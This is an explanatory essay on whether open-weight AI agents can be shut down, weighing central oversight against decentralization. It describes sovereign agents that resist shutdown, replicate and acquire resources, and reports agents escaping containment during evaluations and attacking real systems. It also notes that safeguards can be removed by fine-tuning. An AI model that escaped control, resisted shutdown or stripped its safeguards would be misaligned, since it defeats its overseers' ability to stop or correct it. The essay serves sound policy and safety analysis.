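# Open-weight AI agents beyond the reach of any shutdown authority

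## What an open-weight agent is and what it takes to shut one down

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run, copy and modify it. A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls, and others can use it only as a service. Either kind becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, memory and a loop that lets it take many steps toward a goal without a person directing each one. An open-weight agent can therefore work for hours or days on a machine whose owner has never dealt with the model's developer.

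The developer of a closed model can in principle stop every running copy, which makes it a shutdown authority. An open-weight model has no such authority. Some people conclude that a state or group of states should control who may build, release or run the most capable models, which is known as central oversight. Others favor decentralization. They want capable AI to remain with many independent parties so that no single body can control or withdraw it, and they accept that this leaves no one able to shut down every copy.

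### From a file of numbers to an agent

A model's weights are billions or even trillions of numbers. During training, the developer's computers adjust them little by little until the model's outputs are good. The result is a set of files that can be copied like any other.

Running the model is called inference. A computer loads the weights into memory, feeds in some text and calculates the output piece by piece, without the developer's involvement. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the download page for a large Chinese model on the sharing platform Hugging Face, gives one command to install a free program and another to start the model. The user then sends requests to "localhost", a computer's name for itself. Once the download has finished, none of those requests has to pass through Moonshot.

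Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to change how it behaves. Developers do this routinely. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out in July. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also fine-tune it, and can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

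On its own, the model only answers. A fairly ordinary program, which engineers call a scaffold or harness, turns it into an agent. The program sends the model a goal and a record of what has happened so far, reads the reply, carries out any action it specifies (such as running code or opening a web page), adds the result to the record and repeats the process. Agents used to finish quickly, with a person meaningfully involved. Long unattended runs are now increasingly common, according to *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026), a submission by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

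A running agent thus has several parts, which can be in different places. One participant in the discussion of *But have the weights left the server*, a post about escaped AI, distinguishes three computers: one holds the weights and does the inference, one runs the loop, and one executes the code that the agent writes. At a large developer these are almost surely separate systems, but a hobbyist can put all three on one machine. Moving an agent, rather than starting a fresh one from the same model, also requires moving its instructions and stored memories, which are usually tiny compared with the weights. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organization Apollo Research, use a definition of an AI system that includes certain prompts and databases along with the weights.

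### What it takes to run one

The main hardware requirement is memory, and the amount needed is roughly the number of parameters times the size of each one. A small model with 8 billion parameters, at 8 bits (one byte) each, needs about 8 gigabytes, which the graphics card in a gaming PC can hold.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its download page labels it 8-bit. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up roughly 2,800 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common data-center chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 35 of them. In practice, running the model takes five servers of eight chips each, which leaves a little memory for the text the model is working on. Compressing the weights to 4 bits would halve the memory they need but somewhat reduce the model's quality. Few people have such equipment at home, but a company or university may, and others can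 rent it by the hour.

Kimi K3.1 Pro fits on one or two ordinary hard drives, so far more people can store a copy than can run one.

The hardware barrier also falls over time. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the AI research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best AI from a year or less earlier. If that still holds, capabilities that require a rack of servers this winter will be available on a desktop computer by next winter.

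### How far open-weight models trail

When Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro online on October 23, 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its general index. Only one closed model scored higher, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 58, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that no open-weight or soon-to-be open-weight model had ever come so close. But by December 4 the model trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

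Averages over time are steadier. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag in cyberattack and defense skills seems to be longer. In October, when the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, Epoch estimated that lag at six to seven months. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had tested the earlier GLM-5.2 and estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten.

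These figures may somewhat understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One plausible reason for the difference is that public questions end up in training data. Even with a ten-month lag, a downloadable model will probably match today's best closed model within a year.

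### Five ways to shut a model down

"Shutting down" an AI can mean ending a process, closing an account, withdrawing a service, deleting every copy of the weights or disabling the hardware. Once a model's weights are published, withdrawing the service and deleting every copy become impossible, and the other three methods work only partly. For example, two people might each set up an agent to sell things online, one using Claude Opus 5.5 and the other a downloaded copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and both agents might start cheating customers.

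Either owner can easily stop their agent by killing the program that runs the loop. If the first agent's owner refuses or has vanished, Anthropic can still stop answering the agent's requests, because the model runs on computers Anthropic controls. Moonshot can't do this with the second agent, because every part of it, including the model, runs on computers the owner controls.

Anthropic can close the first owner's account, and the loop will then keep sending requests but get nothing back. The second owner needs no account with Moonshot. If that owner rents the hardware, the cloud company can stop the agent by closing the rental account. But the company has to notice the problem first, and the owner can start again elsewhere from the same files.

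The third measure, withdrawing the service, affects every user at once. If Anthropic stopped offering Opus 5.5, every agent that relied on that service would halt. Kimi K3.1 Pro was in effect a closed model for about its first twelve days, when customers could use it only through Moonshot's own service and the weights were promised by November 4. Moonshot could have withdrawn the model during that time. Europa Press' *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported on November 5 that the weights had been released. Moonshot can still close its service, but that would only inconvenience its paying customers, while the downloaded copies would keep running.

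A developer could conceivably delete every copy of a closed model's weights, as long as nobody has stolen one. Once the weights are published, deleting every copy is practically impossible. Hugging Face could slow new downloads by taking down the download page, but copies already saved on offline hard drives would remain. Even after finding a thousand copies, searchers could not be sure they had found them all.

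The remaining option is to shut down the hardware. Cutting the power stops any model, open-weight or closed, but an authority has to know where the machines are. Anthropic can find out which machines serve Opus 5.5, whereas nobody has a list of the machines that run Kimi. Large models are easier to find because forty data-center chips draw a lot of electricity and usually sit in a building with a landlord and a power contract. A gaming PC running a small model looks like any other gaming PC. An authority that finds the second owner's machine and has the legal right to enter the premises can stop that agent, but any copies on other machines will keep running.

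### Breaking out is not the same as getting away

News coverage tends to use the words "rogue" and "escaped" loosely, covering quite different events. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Sourbut writes that the first two have already happened and that the other two are still hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

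Breaking in means getting into somebody else's system without permission, as human hackers do. Sourbut points out that such hacking already costs the world trillions of dollars a year and that societies mostly manage it. Breaking out means leaving the sandbox, the restricted environment in which a developer has placed the agent. An agent can do this without its weights being moved. In a full escape, the agent gets a working copy of itself running on machines outside its developer's control. Infiltration means that an agent uses its position against an organization that let it in to do a job.

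Whether an agent has only broken out or fully escaped determines which of the five shutdown measures still work. An agent that has only broken out still runs its model on the developer's computers, so the developer can cut it off. The discussion of *But have the weights left the server* describes an intermediate case, in which the agent's loop moves to an outside machine and uses stolen credentials to keep calling the model. Identifying and closing the account it uses would stop this agent too.

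Most of the obstacles to full escape do not apply to an open-weight agent. It does not need to steal its weights, because anyone, including the agent itself, can download them. It still has to find a machine and pay for it.

A *rogue agent* acts outside what its operator authorized, wherever it runs. A *persistent agent* runs outside human control but still pursues a fixed, limited goal, such as sending spam for an owner who has since disappeared. A *sovereign agent* keeps itself running and pursues its own survival indefinitely. The last two definitions come from CNAS's autumn 2026 report *Sovereign Agents*. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) contrasts agents that go rogue on a task with agents that never stop.

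An agent can be rogue without being sovereign. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but Hyperdimensional's *On the loose* observes that their weights stayed on OpenAI's machines, and that the agents neither copied those weights nor looked for other computers to run on. As a last resort, someone could have unplugged the hardware.

People often describe the worst of these cases as loss of control, meaning that people can no longer stop or correct what an AI system is doing. Stix and colleagues found that some definitions require that there be no clear path back to control, while others, including the one in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, do not. Their own scheme rates events by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. The lowest category is deviations, which are relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage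 but can still be contained, perhaps with great effort and expense. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. The lack of an off switch mainly affects how hard the harm is to interrupt, so an agent that nobody can stop might still do less harm than one that somebody stops after an hour.

### The older argument, about people

The dispute over open weights began with what *people* might do with them. Keeping the most capable models in the hands of a few companies or governments limits misuse, but gives those few power over everyone else. If the models spread, nobody can monopolize them or take them away, but criminals get them too. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports on an open letter from each side in the summer of 2026, one about the importance of open-weight models and one calling for control over the pace of AI development.

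According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), defenders of openness say that users can adapt the models to their needs and work together on them more easily. Users can also remove the safeguards. A closed developer can watch for abuse and block the abuser, but no one controls access to an open-weight model, which is why The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* calls the safeguards easy to bypass.

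The two sides mainly disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from open-weight models. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during the July break-in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, replies in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. An experiment by Epoch AI gives this reply some support. GLM-5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Although defenders had found the flaws first, users were still exposed until the update arrived.

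Both sides of that argument assume a human attacker, someone the police can look for, deter or arrest. When the agent is acting on its own, there may be no such person, and ending the harm means finding and stopping the copies. Wide release gives a runaway agent more places to keep running, but it also gives more people capable models to fight it with.

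## The case for central oversight when released weights cannot be recalled

People can live with most accidents because they can stop them and repair the damage. Supporters of central oversight think losing control of a capable open-weight agent could be an exception, in which case states have to prevent it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* makes a similar argument about dangerous technology in general.

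### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay critical of his paper, explains that a white ball is a technology that greatly improves people's lives, while a black ball is one that "by default destroys the civilization that invents it." Many real inventions are gray, somewhere in between. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, but Bostrom thinks this is mostly luck, and nobody can put a ball back once it is out.

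The paper's main example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make at home from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real bombs need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are so hard to produce that only states have managed it. The physicists who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction could not have known this. If the easy version had worked, a few murderous people in each country could have destroyed its cities.

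Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which is roughly the present one, states cannot watch people closely enough to reliably prevent even crimes that almost everyone opposes, and no world body can reliably make states act together. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

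Bostrom sets a high bar for "devastation". *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports his definition as at least 15% of the world's population dead, or world GDP down by more than half for over a decade. Today, 15% of the population is about 1.2 billion people. The post also says Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true.

Bostrom doubts that halting research or changing people's motives would do much about a black ball, so he focuses on preventive policing and global governance. Preventive policing means catching people before they act. In the extreme version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software screens the recordings, and officers step in when something looks wrong. Global governance would deal with dangers that come from states, which policing cannot address. Bostrom acknowledges that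 such powers could produce a tyranny and does not recommend building them now. He claims only that the world would need much more preventive policing and global governance if there is a black ball in the urn.

### Harm without a villain

An agent can escape the control of someone who meant no harm, whereas a homemade bomb requires someone who intends to use it. A hobbyist might give an agent a vague goal, a rented server and a payment account, and then forget about it. The test for loss of control in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* is whether the operator can still "prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes, whatever the operator intended.

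A capable agent is dangerous in the hands of careless people as well as the very few who would use Bostrom's bomb. There are a lot of careless people, so the group to worry about is much larger. They are also harder to deter, because the threat of prison does little to someone who doesn't think they are doing anything risky.

Some people will deliberately give up control of an agent. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, describes ChaosGPT, an agent that an anonymous developer set up in April 2023 with instructions to "destroy humanity" and "attain immortality". It did no serious damage because the models of the time were very bad at long tasks. Criminals and governments have more practical reasons to want agents that work unattended. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy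 (IAPS), covers agents that could conduct cyberattacks by themselves, and lists sustained loss of control over them as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome.

The other difference from an ordinary accident is that the mistake may be made at release, long before any agent escapes. One reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that people can later draw abilities out of a published model that nobody could draw out when it was released. Meta released the weights of Llama 3 405B in July 2024. By February 2025, other people had assembled only 1,000 worked examples that anyone could use to cheaply fine-tune it to reason at length before answering. An honest safety test in July 2024 could have missed this. The reader concluded that regulators should judge models by the computing power used to train them, because what people can get out of a model will change, "while proliferation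 is immediately irreversible." That would catch models whose dangers appear late, but it would also hold back many that never become dangerous.

### The argument in seven premises

Supporters differ in emphasis, but the full argument from irreversibility to central oversight needs all of the following:

1. Open-weight models can already run sovereign agents, or soon will.
2. Developers will keep publishing such models after the danger becomes apparent.
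3. Among the many people who run them, someone will lose control of an agent or give it up deliberately.
4. Nobody can count on stopping that agent afterward.
5. An agent that nobody stops could do catastrophic harm, even with other people and other AI systems working against it.
6. States can keep such models from spreading.
7. The powers they would need for this are less dangerous than the agents.

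The first five premises describe a problem, and the last two present central oversight as a solution with acceptable downsides. Several of the people discussed below accept all of the first five premises but still reject central oversight.

### What a sovereign agent would have to do

*Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*, a CNAS report by Ben Hayum, Janet Egan and Caleb Withers, makes the fullest case for premise 1. Its much-quoted line is "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon." Hermes (2026) lists seven capabilities from the report in *Guilty On Two Counts*, an AI-written summary on a personal blog.

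An agent has what the report calls minimal sovereignty if it can keep its own model and hardware running and change its own directives. Expanded sovereignty adds five more capabilities: acquiring resources, growing a population spread over many machines, coordinating that population, resisting shutdown and improving itself. The phrase "proliferation with no kill switch" describes what happens when an agent has enough of these capabilities.

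The distinction is useful because the two levels call for different responses. A minimally sovereign agent might be a single program on one server that it pays to rent. It could be difficult to find, but one raid would end it, whereas an agent with a distributed population of copies would survive the raid.

The AI agent behind the blog jokingly grades itself against the list, but the exercise is also a decent illustration. The agent runs on a home server and recently edited its own job description, which it counts as a minimal change to its directives. It does not sustain its own hosting, because a human pays the electricity bill. Most unattended agents today probably also depend on an owner who can end their hosting by not paying.

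Open weights help mainly with hosting, because the agent can download its own model and only has to find and pay for the hardware.

According to Hermes, the CNAS report cites the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity evaluations and attacked real systems. Moonshot and Alibaba, which both publish weights, reportedly had escapes as well. The report calls these "warning shots". They are good evidence for premise 3, since they show capable agents breaking out of a restricted environment and attacking outside systems without being asked to. The evidence for premise 1 is weaker, because the episodes were narrow and the agents were not trying to survive indefinitely. The blog concludes that the threat framing goes further than the evidence supports, so it denies premise 1 for now. Replication experiments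 test that premise more directly.

### Whether developers would stop in time

Many safety researchers used to deny premise 2. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* describes an August 2024 visit to a research center, where its author asked why nearly all work on controlling AI dealt with models inside the big companies. The usual answer was that the best closed models would stay well ahead, so any dangerous behavior would appear there first and the world would have time to stop the release of open-weight models with the same abilities.

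The post gives four reasons to doubt this. Companies might keep a serious incident to themselves. Researchers have no agreed standard for what counts as serious. Some developers would keep releasing weights anyway, and one capable open-weight model poses roughly the same risk as a dozen. No government had committed to intervening.

As of the end of 2026, the worry about secrecy has held up least well, since four leading companies disclosed escapes within one summer. But the disclosures did not lead to what the researchers expected. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro that November, a few months after the warning shots and reportedly after one of its own. The time available to negotiate a global agreement has also shrunk. The post relied on an Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models trailed by about a year, and described even that as too short. Epoch's more recent figure for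 the average lag is four months.

If the summer's events were not alarming enough to slow any major release, it is hard to say what would be, short of serious damage. A defender of the older view could reply, perhaps rightly, that nobody has yet seen a closed model clearly dangerous enough to justify a halt, so the real test is still to come.

### Many operators, each with a small risk

Premise 3 is partly a matter of arithmetic. The figures in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose that each party holding the weights of a dangerous model has a 0.1% chance per year of losing control of an agent. If there are *n* such operators and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of them loses an agent within the year is

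1 − 0.999ⁿ

With five operators, such as five closely supervised companies, this comes to about 0.5%. With a thousand, it is about 63%. To bring it back down to 0.5%, each of the thousand would have to be about 200 times as careful as the five companies, and they seem more likely to be less careful.

The number of operators is only part of the difference. A closed model can also have thousands of customers, any of whom could lose track of an agent, but its developer can stop answering that agent's requests. The example therefore also needs to cover how long a lost agent keeps running.

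Suppose a lost agent does $1,000 of damage a day. If someone stops it after two days, the damage is $2,000. If nobody ever stops it, the damage reaches $365,000 after a year and continues to grow. Multiplying by the average number of agents lost per year (0.005 for five operators and one for a thousand) gives the expected damage in the twelve months after an escape:

| | Stopped after two days | Never stopped |
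|---|---|---|
| Five operators | $10 | $1,825 |
| A thousand operators | $2,000 | $365,000 |

In this example, losing the off switch does nearly as much harm as going from five operators to a thousand, and the two effects multiply. The off switch also matters more over longer periods, because the figures in the right-hand column keep rising every year.

The example so far assumes that the lost agent remains a single copy. If the number of copies doubled at the end of every month and each copy did the same daily damage, one escape would cost about $125 million in the first year. Such growth is the main reason supporters of central oversight talk about catastrophe, but it is much less certain than the rest of the example.

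### Copies of one model can fail together

The formula treats the thousand operators as independent. But if they all run the same model, their copies share the same flaws, and whatever makes one copy misbehave may well affect the others. Critics can therefore fairly say that 63% is too high.

Suppose instead that the model has a one-in-ten chance of containing a hidden flaw that gives each operator a 1% chance per year of losing an agent, and that nobody loses one without the flaw. The average risk per operator is still 0.1%. But the chance that at least one of the thousand operators loses an agent falls from 63% to about 10%, while for five operators it stays at about 0.5%. Wide release therefore still multiplies the risk, but by about 20 instead of more than 100.

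If the shared flaw exists, about ten operators lose an agent in the same year. The average is still one lost agent per year, so nothing in the table changes. A shared flaw is less dangerous than independent ones if a single lost agent is enough to cause a catastrophe, because fewer years have any losses, but it is more dangerous if a catastrophe takes many lost agents at once.

Flaws are harder to repair in an open-weight model. A developer that keeps its weights private can replace a flawed model for every customer. Moonshot could publish a corrected version of its open-weight model Kimi, but it could not make anyone install it, and people who had removed the safeguards on purpose would have little reason to.

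In practice, operators fine-tune their copies and connect them to different tools, so their failures would be partly correlated. Several models will also be in circulation. The objection is a good reason not to quote the 63% as a forecast, but the comparison between few operators and many mostly holds.

Mark Zuckerberg denies premise 3 on different grounds. In a 2024 essay quoted in *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, he says open-source AI should be significantly safer against unintentional harm, including self-replication, because many people can scrutinize it. Scrutiny would lower each operator's risk, but it would have to do so a great deal to offset the added risk of having a thousand operators, and the people who find a flaw still can't fix other people's copies.

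### Whether defenders could cope

Anyone who thinks security teams could track down a lost agent much as they track down malware rejects premise 4. The CNAS paper seems to partly share this view. It recommends a public-private body modeled on the group that fought the Conficker worm, which would have little purpose if escaped agents were unstoppable.

A commenter on the LessWrong post, who works on controlling AI, raised the main objection to premise 5. The commenter argued that the world is better off if at least some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, have well-controlled models, because those models can defend against the uncontrolled ones and compete with them for resources. Dean Ball makes a related case in Hyperdimensional and concludes that people need more open-weight models for self-defense.

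These replies have different implications for central oversight. It fits well with a defense that depends on the strongest models being in responsible hands, since it would try to keep them there, but it would undermine a defense that depends on as many people as possible having a capable model. Shared flaws are a problem for the second kind of defense, because a defender who runs the same model as the attacker may find it failing in the same way at the same time.

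### Whether states could keep weights from spreading

Premise 6 is the weakest part of the argument. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* accepts most of the diagnosis but gives one of the best explanations of this weakness. It argues that restrictions would have to be global, because a company in a country that banned open-weight models could open a subsidiary in one that didn't, and an agent lost anywhere could do harm everywhere. At least the US, the EU, China and Russia would have to agree, and quickly. Even then, weights would leak. In early 2023 Meta shared its Llama weights with selected researchers, and within about a week anyone could download them.

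Enforcement would also have to work far better than it does for other illegal files. Decades of copyright law have not stopped people from pirating films, and child abuse material is still available online despite severe penalties. Preventing nearly all access to published models might therefore take extreme penalties and surveillance, which the post illustrates with Bostrom's "High-Tech Panopticon". The post describes such a regime as probably unrealistic without a global catastrophe to motivate it. It does not support regulating open-weight AI today and calls for research into alternatives. Ball rejects premise 6 more flatly and doesn't think a ban would help.

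Some supporters argue that oversight can work without tracking down every copy of released weights. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, takes this approach and lists "unleashed AI agents" among the ways people could lose control. It draws on the nonproliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, in which states restrict ingredients such as enriched uranium but don't try to suppress all the knowledge. For AI, this would mean tracking advanced chips, guarding the weights of the most dangerous models against theft, and building safeguards into the models that people can use, in order to keep catastrophic capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Major powers would deter each other, including by threatening to sabotage a rival's project.

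One reader of the LessWrong post argued that if computing power is the real barrier, publishing weights matters less than it seems, because the file is not much use without hardware to run it. The reader made an exception for dangerous weapons, since getting instructions for one takes only a trivial amount of computing. A growing population of agents, by contrast, needs hardware for every copy. Chip controls are therefore better suited to the worst version of the runaway-agent problem than to weapon recipes. They would do little about a small model on a gaming PC, and small models keep improving.

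The CNAS recommendations are more modest than a ban or a chip regime. As Hermes lists them, AI companies should cover sovereign agents in their safety frameworks and evaluate models for the relevant capabilities. Lawmakers should require transparency and incident reports. Developers and government agencies should jointly build isolated test environments and kill switches, and Congress should make whoever releases a sovereign agent legally responsible for the damage it does. None of these would by itself stop a company from publishing weights. Liability might make a cautious company hesitate, depending on whether "release" covers publishing a model or only setting an agent loose, but it can do little about an anonymous operator with no money. The best-known report on agents without a kill switch therefore supports the alarming premises but recommends relatively little central control.

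Getting governments to cooperate is also a problem. When the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, other countries worried mainly about American control over a "kill switch", according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*. The episode made them keener to have their own AI. The same analysis suggests that this could change once powerful models are widespread and able to do serious harm across borders, because shared safety would then matter more to everyone. That is plausible, but it won't reassure anyone who accepts the argument from irreversibility, because the weights will already be out by the time the harm has persuaded governments to cooperate.

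### The price of control

The most principled objections are to Premise 7. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom fears, and warns of the downsides of relying too heavily on governance. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, calls it dangerously unclear who would operate an AI kill switch, what it would turn off and when using it would be justified.

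Supporters of central oversight can reply that if a legislature restricts open-weight models too much, it can repeal the law the next year and lose only a year of benefits, whereas a developer that publishes the wrong model can't take it back. This is a strong reason for caution about individual releases, but it gets weaker as the controls get stronger. A temporary licensing rule is easy to undo, but a worldwide system that tracks chips, searches computers and punishes possession of forbidden files would be much harder to dismantle, particularly if the people running it didn't want to give it up.

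## The case for decentralization and against a universal off switch

Supporters of central oversight worry that a published model can't be recalled, but opponents have the same worry about the controls. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded fast.ai, a group that teaches people to build AI, warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that rules on who may develop powerful AI could be impossible to undo. He also warned that they could create an imbalance of power so severe that it destroys society.

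Opponents of oversight make four main arguments. They argue that a body that can stop every AI can also disarm everyone else, and that many independent defenders would cope with a rogue agent better than one gatekeeper would. They also argue that regulators should count only the risk that openness adds to the risk from closed models and other tools, and that restrictions bind people who obey the law but leave the dangerous copies running. The people who developed these arguments were mostly thinking about people who misuse AI, such as criminals, and some of the arguments are much stronger than others when the danger is an agent that nobody controls.

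### Who would hold the switch

Howard starts from the premise that people with a model's weights can study its internals and use it to build the next model, while customers of a service get only what the owner chooses to offer. If most people come to read and write through such a service, its owner can shape what they believe.

Howard was answering a 2023 white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and possibly licenses to develop them. Many of its authors had ties to OpenAI or Google. Howard thinks a licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world, because it would decide who could build the most powerful technology. People who crave power would try to get jobs there or at the companies it licensed. The result would be regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the body that is supposed to restrain it.

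Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, is more worried about AI than Howard is but shares this fear. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) calls for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without giving more power to a central authority. Buterin argues that the danger often comes from central authorities themselves. Governments funded risky virus research that may have started the Covid pandemic, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely to cause an AI disaster, and expects any government to exempt its own military from its safety rules. An off switch with that exemption would not apply to the military AI that Buterin fears most.

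Buterin's followers seem to share the distrust. In 2023 he asked them on three platforms whether they would rather let one group monopolize advanced AI or make everyone wait ten years for it. Most chose the delay in all nine polls, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body. His followers are not a representative sample, but the result suggests that a world AI agency might struggle to win the public's trust.

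This objection to a universal off switch concerns the people who control it, so it applies whether the switch is meant to stop runaway agents or crime. A switch that can stop every copy of a model can also stop the copy that a newspaper or an opposition party relies on, even if it is meant only for runaway agents.

Someone who worries only about misuse can argue that a free society has to put up with some crime. That argument is harder to make about a growing population of agents that gathers money and machines and resists shutdown, because those agents would be an unaccountable power too. Buterin admits that decentralizing AI without also building defenses offers no good answer to the risk that AIs disempower humanity.

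The best answer from the oversight side is to divide control of the switch among several parties, so that no government or company can use it alone. Buterin partly accepts this. If liability rules proved too weak, he would support a temporary worldwide pause on industrial AI chips, controlled by several international bodies and with no way to exempt anyone. He seems to object mainly to a switch whose holder can turn off other people's AI and keep its own running.

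### How the US government switched off Fable

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most powerful public model, along with Mythos 5, which it offered mostly to vetted organizations. Fable refused certain questions about cybersecurity and biological research. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, it also gave degraded answers about how to build powerful AI models, which was controversial. Three years earlier, Howard had described this situation, in which the company has the full model while customers get a reduced one.

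Anthropic received an order from the US government at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, June 12, according to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*. The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive goods from going abroad, to bar the company from providing either model to any foreign national. Fortune (2026) notes that this included foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its letter, the department required a license for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the models and threatened financial and civil penalties, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

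Anthropic ran the models on a shared cloud service and did not try to sort its customers by nationality. It switched both models off for everyone that night, including Americans. Its older models kept working.

Accounts differ on the reason for the order. An official told Axios that the administration had failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. *Fable's Return and Fallout* traces the order to researchers at Amazon, who had used Fable to get information about conducting a cyberattack. Anthropic said the order gave no specifics. According to DW, the company believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, but Anthropic's own tests of the method had found only a few known bugs. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding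 and worked to restore access, and Fable later returned.

Many of the people who lost access were cybersecurity defenders. Tech Brew's *Why the US gov forced Anthropic's top models offline* reports that more than 40 signers of a letter, led by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, warned that the ban could backfire by taking the best defensive AI from teams racing to fix vulnerabilities. The article also reports that the European Commission called the episode a reason to strengthen Europe's "technological sovereignty".

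Other reactions abroad were similar. The British Labour MP Al Carns wrote that the model "got switched off by a foreign government" while British researchers were studying it and British hospitals were piloting it. He wanted Britain to develop its own model. French President Emmanuel Macron, speaking in Nice that Sunday, promoted a joint AI effort with India, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (2026).

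The episode is strong evidence that a government can get a leading closed model switched off within hours, without a public explanation, and that doing so can harm many people the order doesn't name. It is weaker evidence of capture, because the officials' stated concern was national security and the models became available again. Supporters of oversight can fairly say that this is what happens without a proper regulator. By several accounts, including The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, this was the first export control aimed at specific AI models, so officials were improvising with a law written for other things. A better law could require published reasons, a hearing and an end date.

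But a better American law would do little for Carns or Macron, who would still depend on a switch that Washington controls. Their proposals would not produce decentralization in Buterin's sense either. France and India could shut off a closed model they built together, and Brazilians who relied on it would be in the position the British were in that June. Countries that can't afford to train a leading model can download an open-weight one instead. The Fable order could not have disabled a downloaded copy of Kimi. Each time a government uses its off switch on a closed model, it gives everyone else a reason to prefer models without one.

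### Many defenders instead of one gatekeeper

Howard supports openness because he believes most people do not want to hurt anyone. He argues that if everyone has the best models, far more people will use them to protect than to attack, and experts on cybersecurity and biological weapons can study the dangers directly and share what they find. Keeping the models within one company would leave everyone else depending on that company to notice every threat.

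Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make a more detailed version of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They favor resilience, which means preparing society to withstand shocks, including the sudden release of a dangerous model. They want policymakers to reject nonproliferation, which limits who can get powerful AI, for example through licenses or a ban on open-weight models.

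Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that trick people into giving up passwords. A persuasive email can be used for marketing or fraud, and the model has no information about what the sender will do with it. Making the model refuse would therefore block honest users or miss criminals. Spam filters, browser warnings and staff training work better, regardless of who or what wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor call these defenses "downstream" of the model.

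They also think AI helps defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because a company can search its own systems for flaws and fix them before anyone else finds them. Google, for instance, has added language models to its tools for testing open-source software. They argue that licensing also carries a risk of shared flaws if thousands of services depend on one approved model. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

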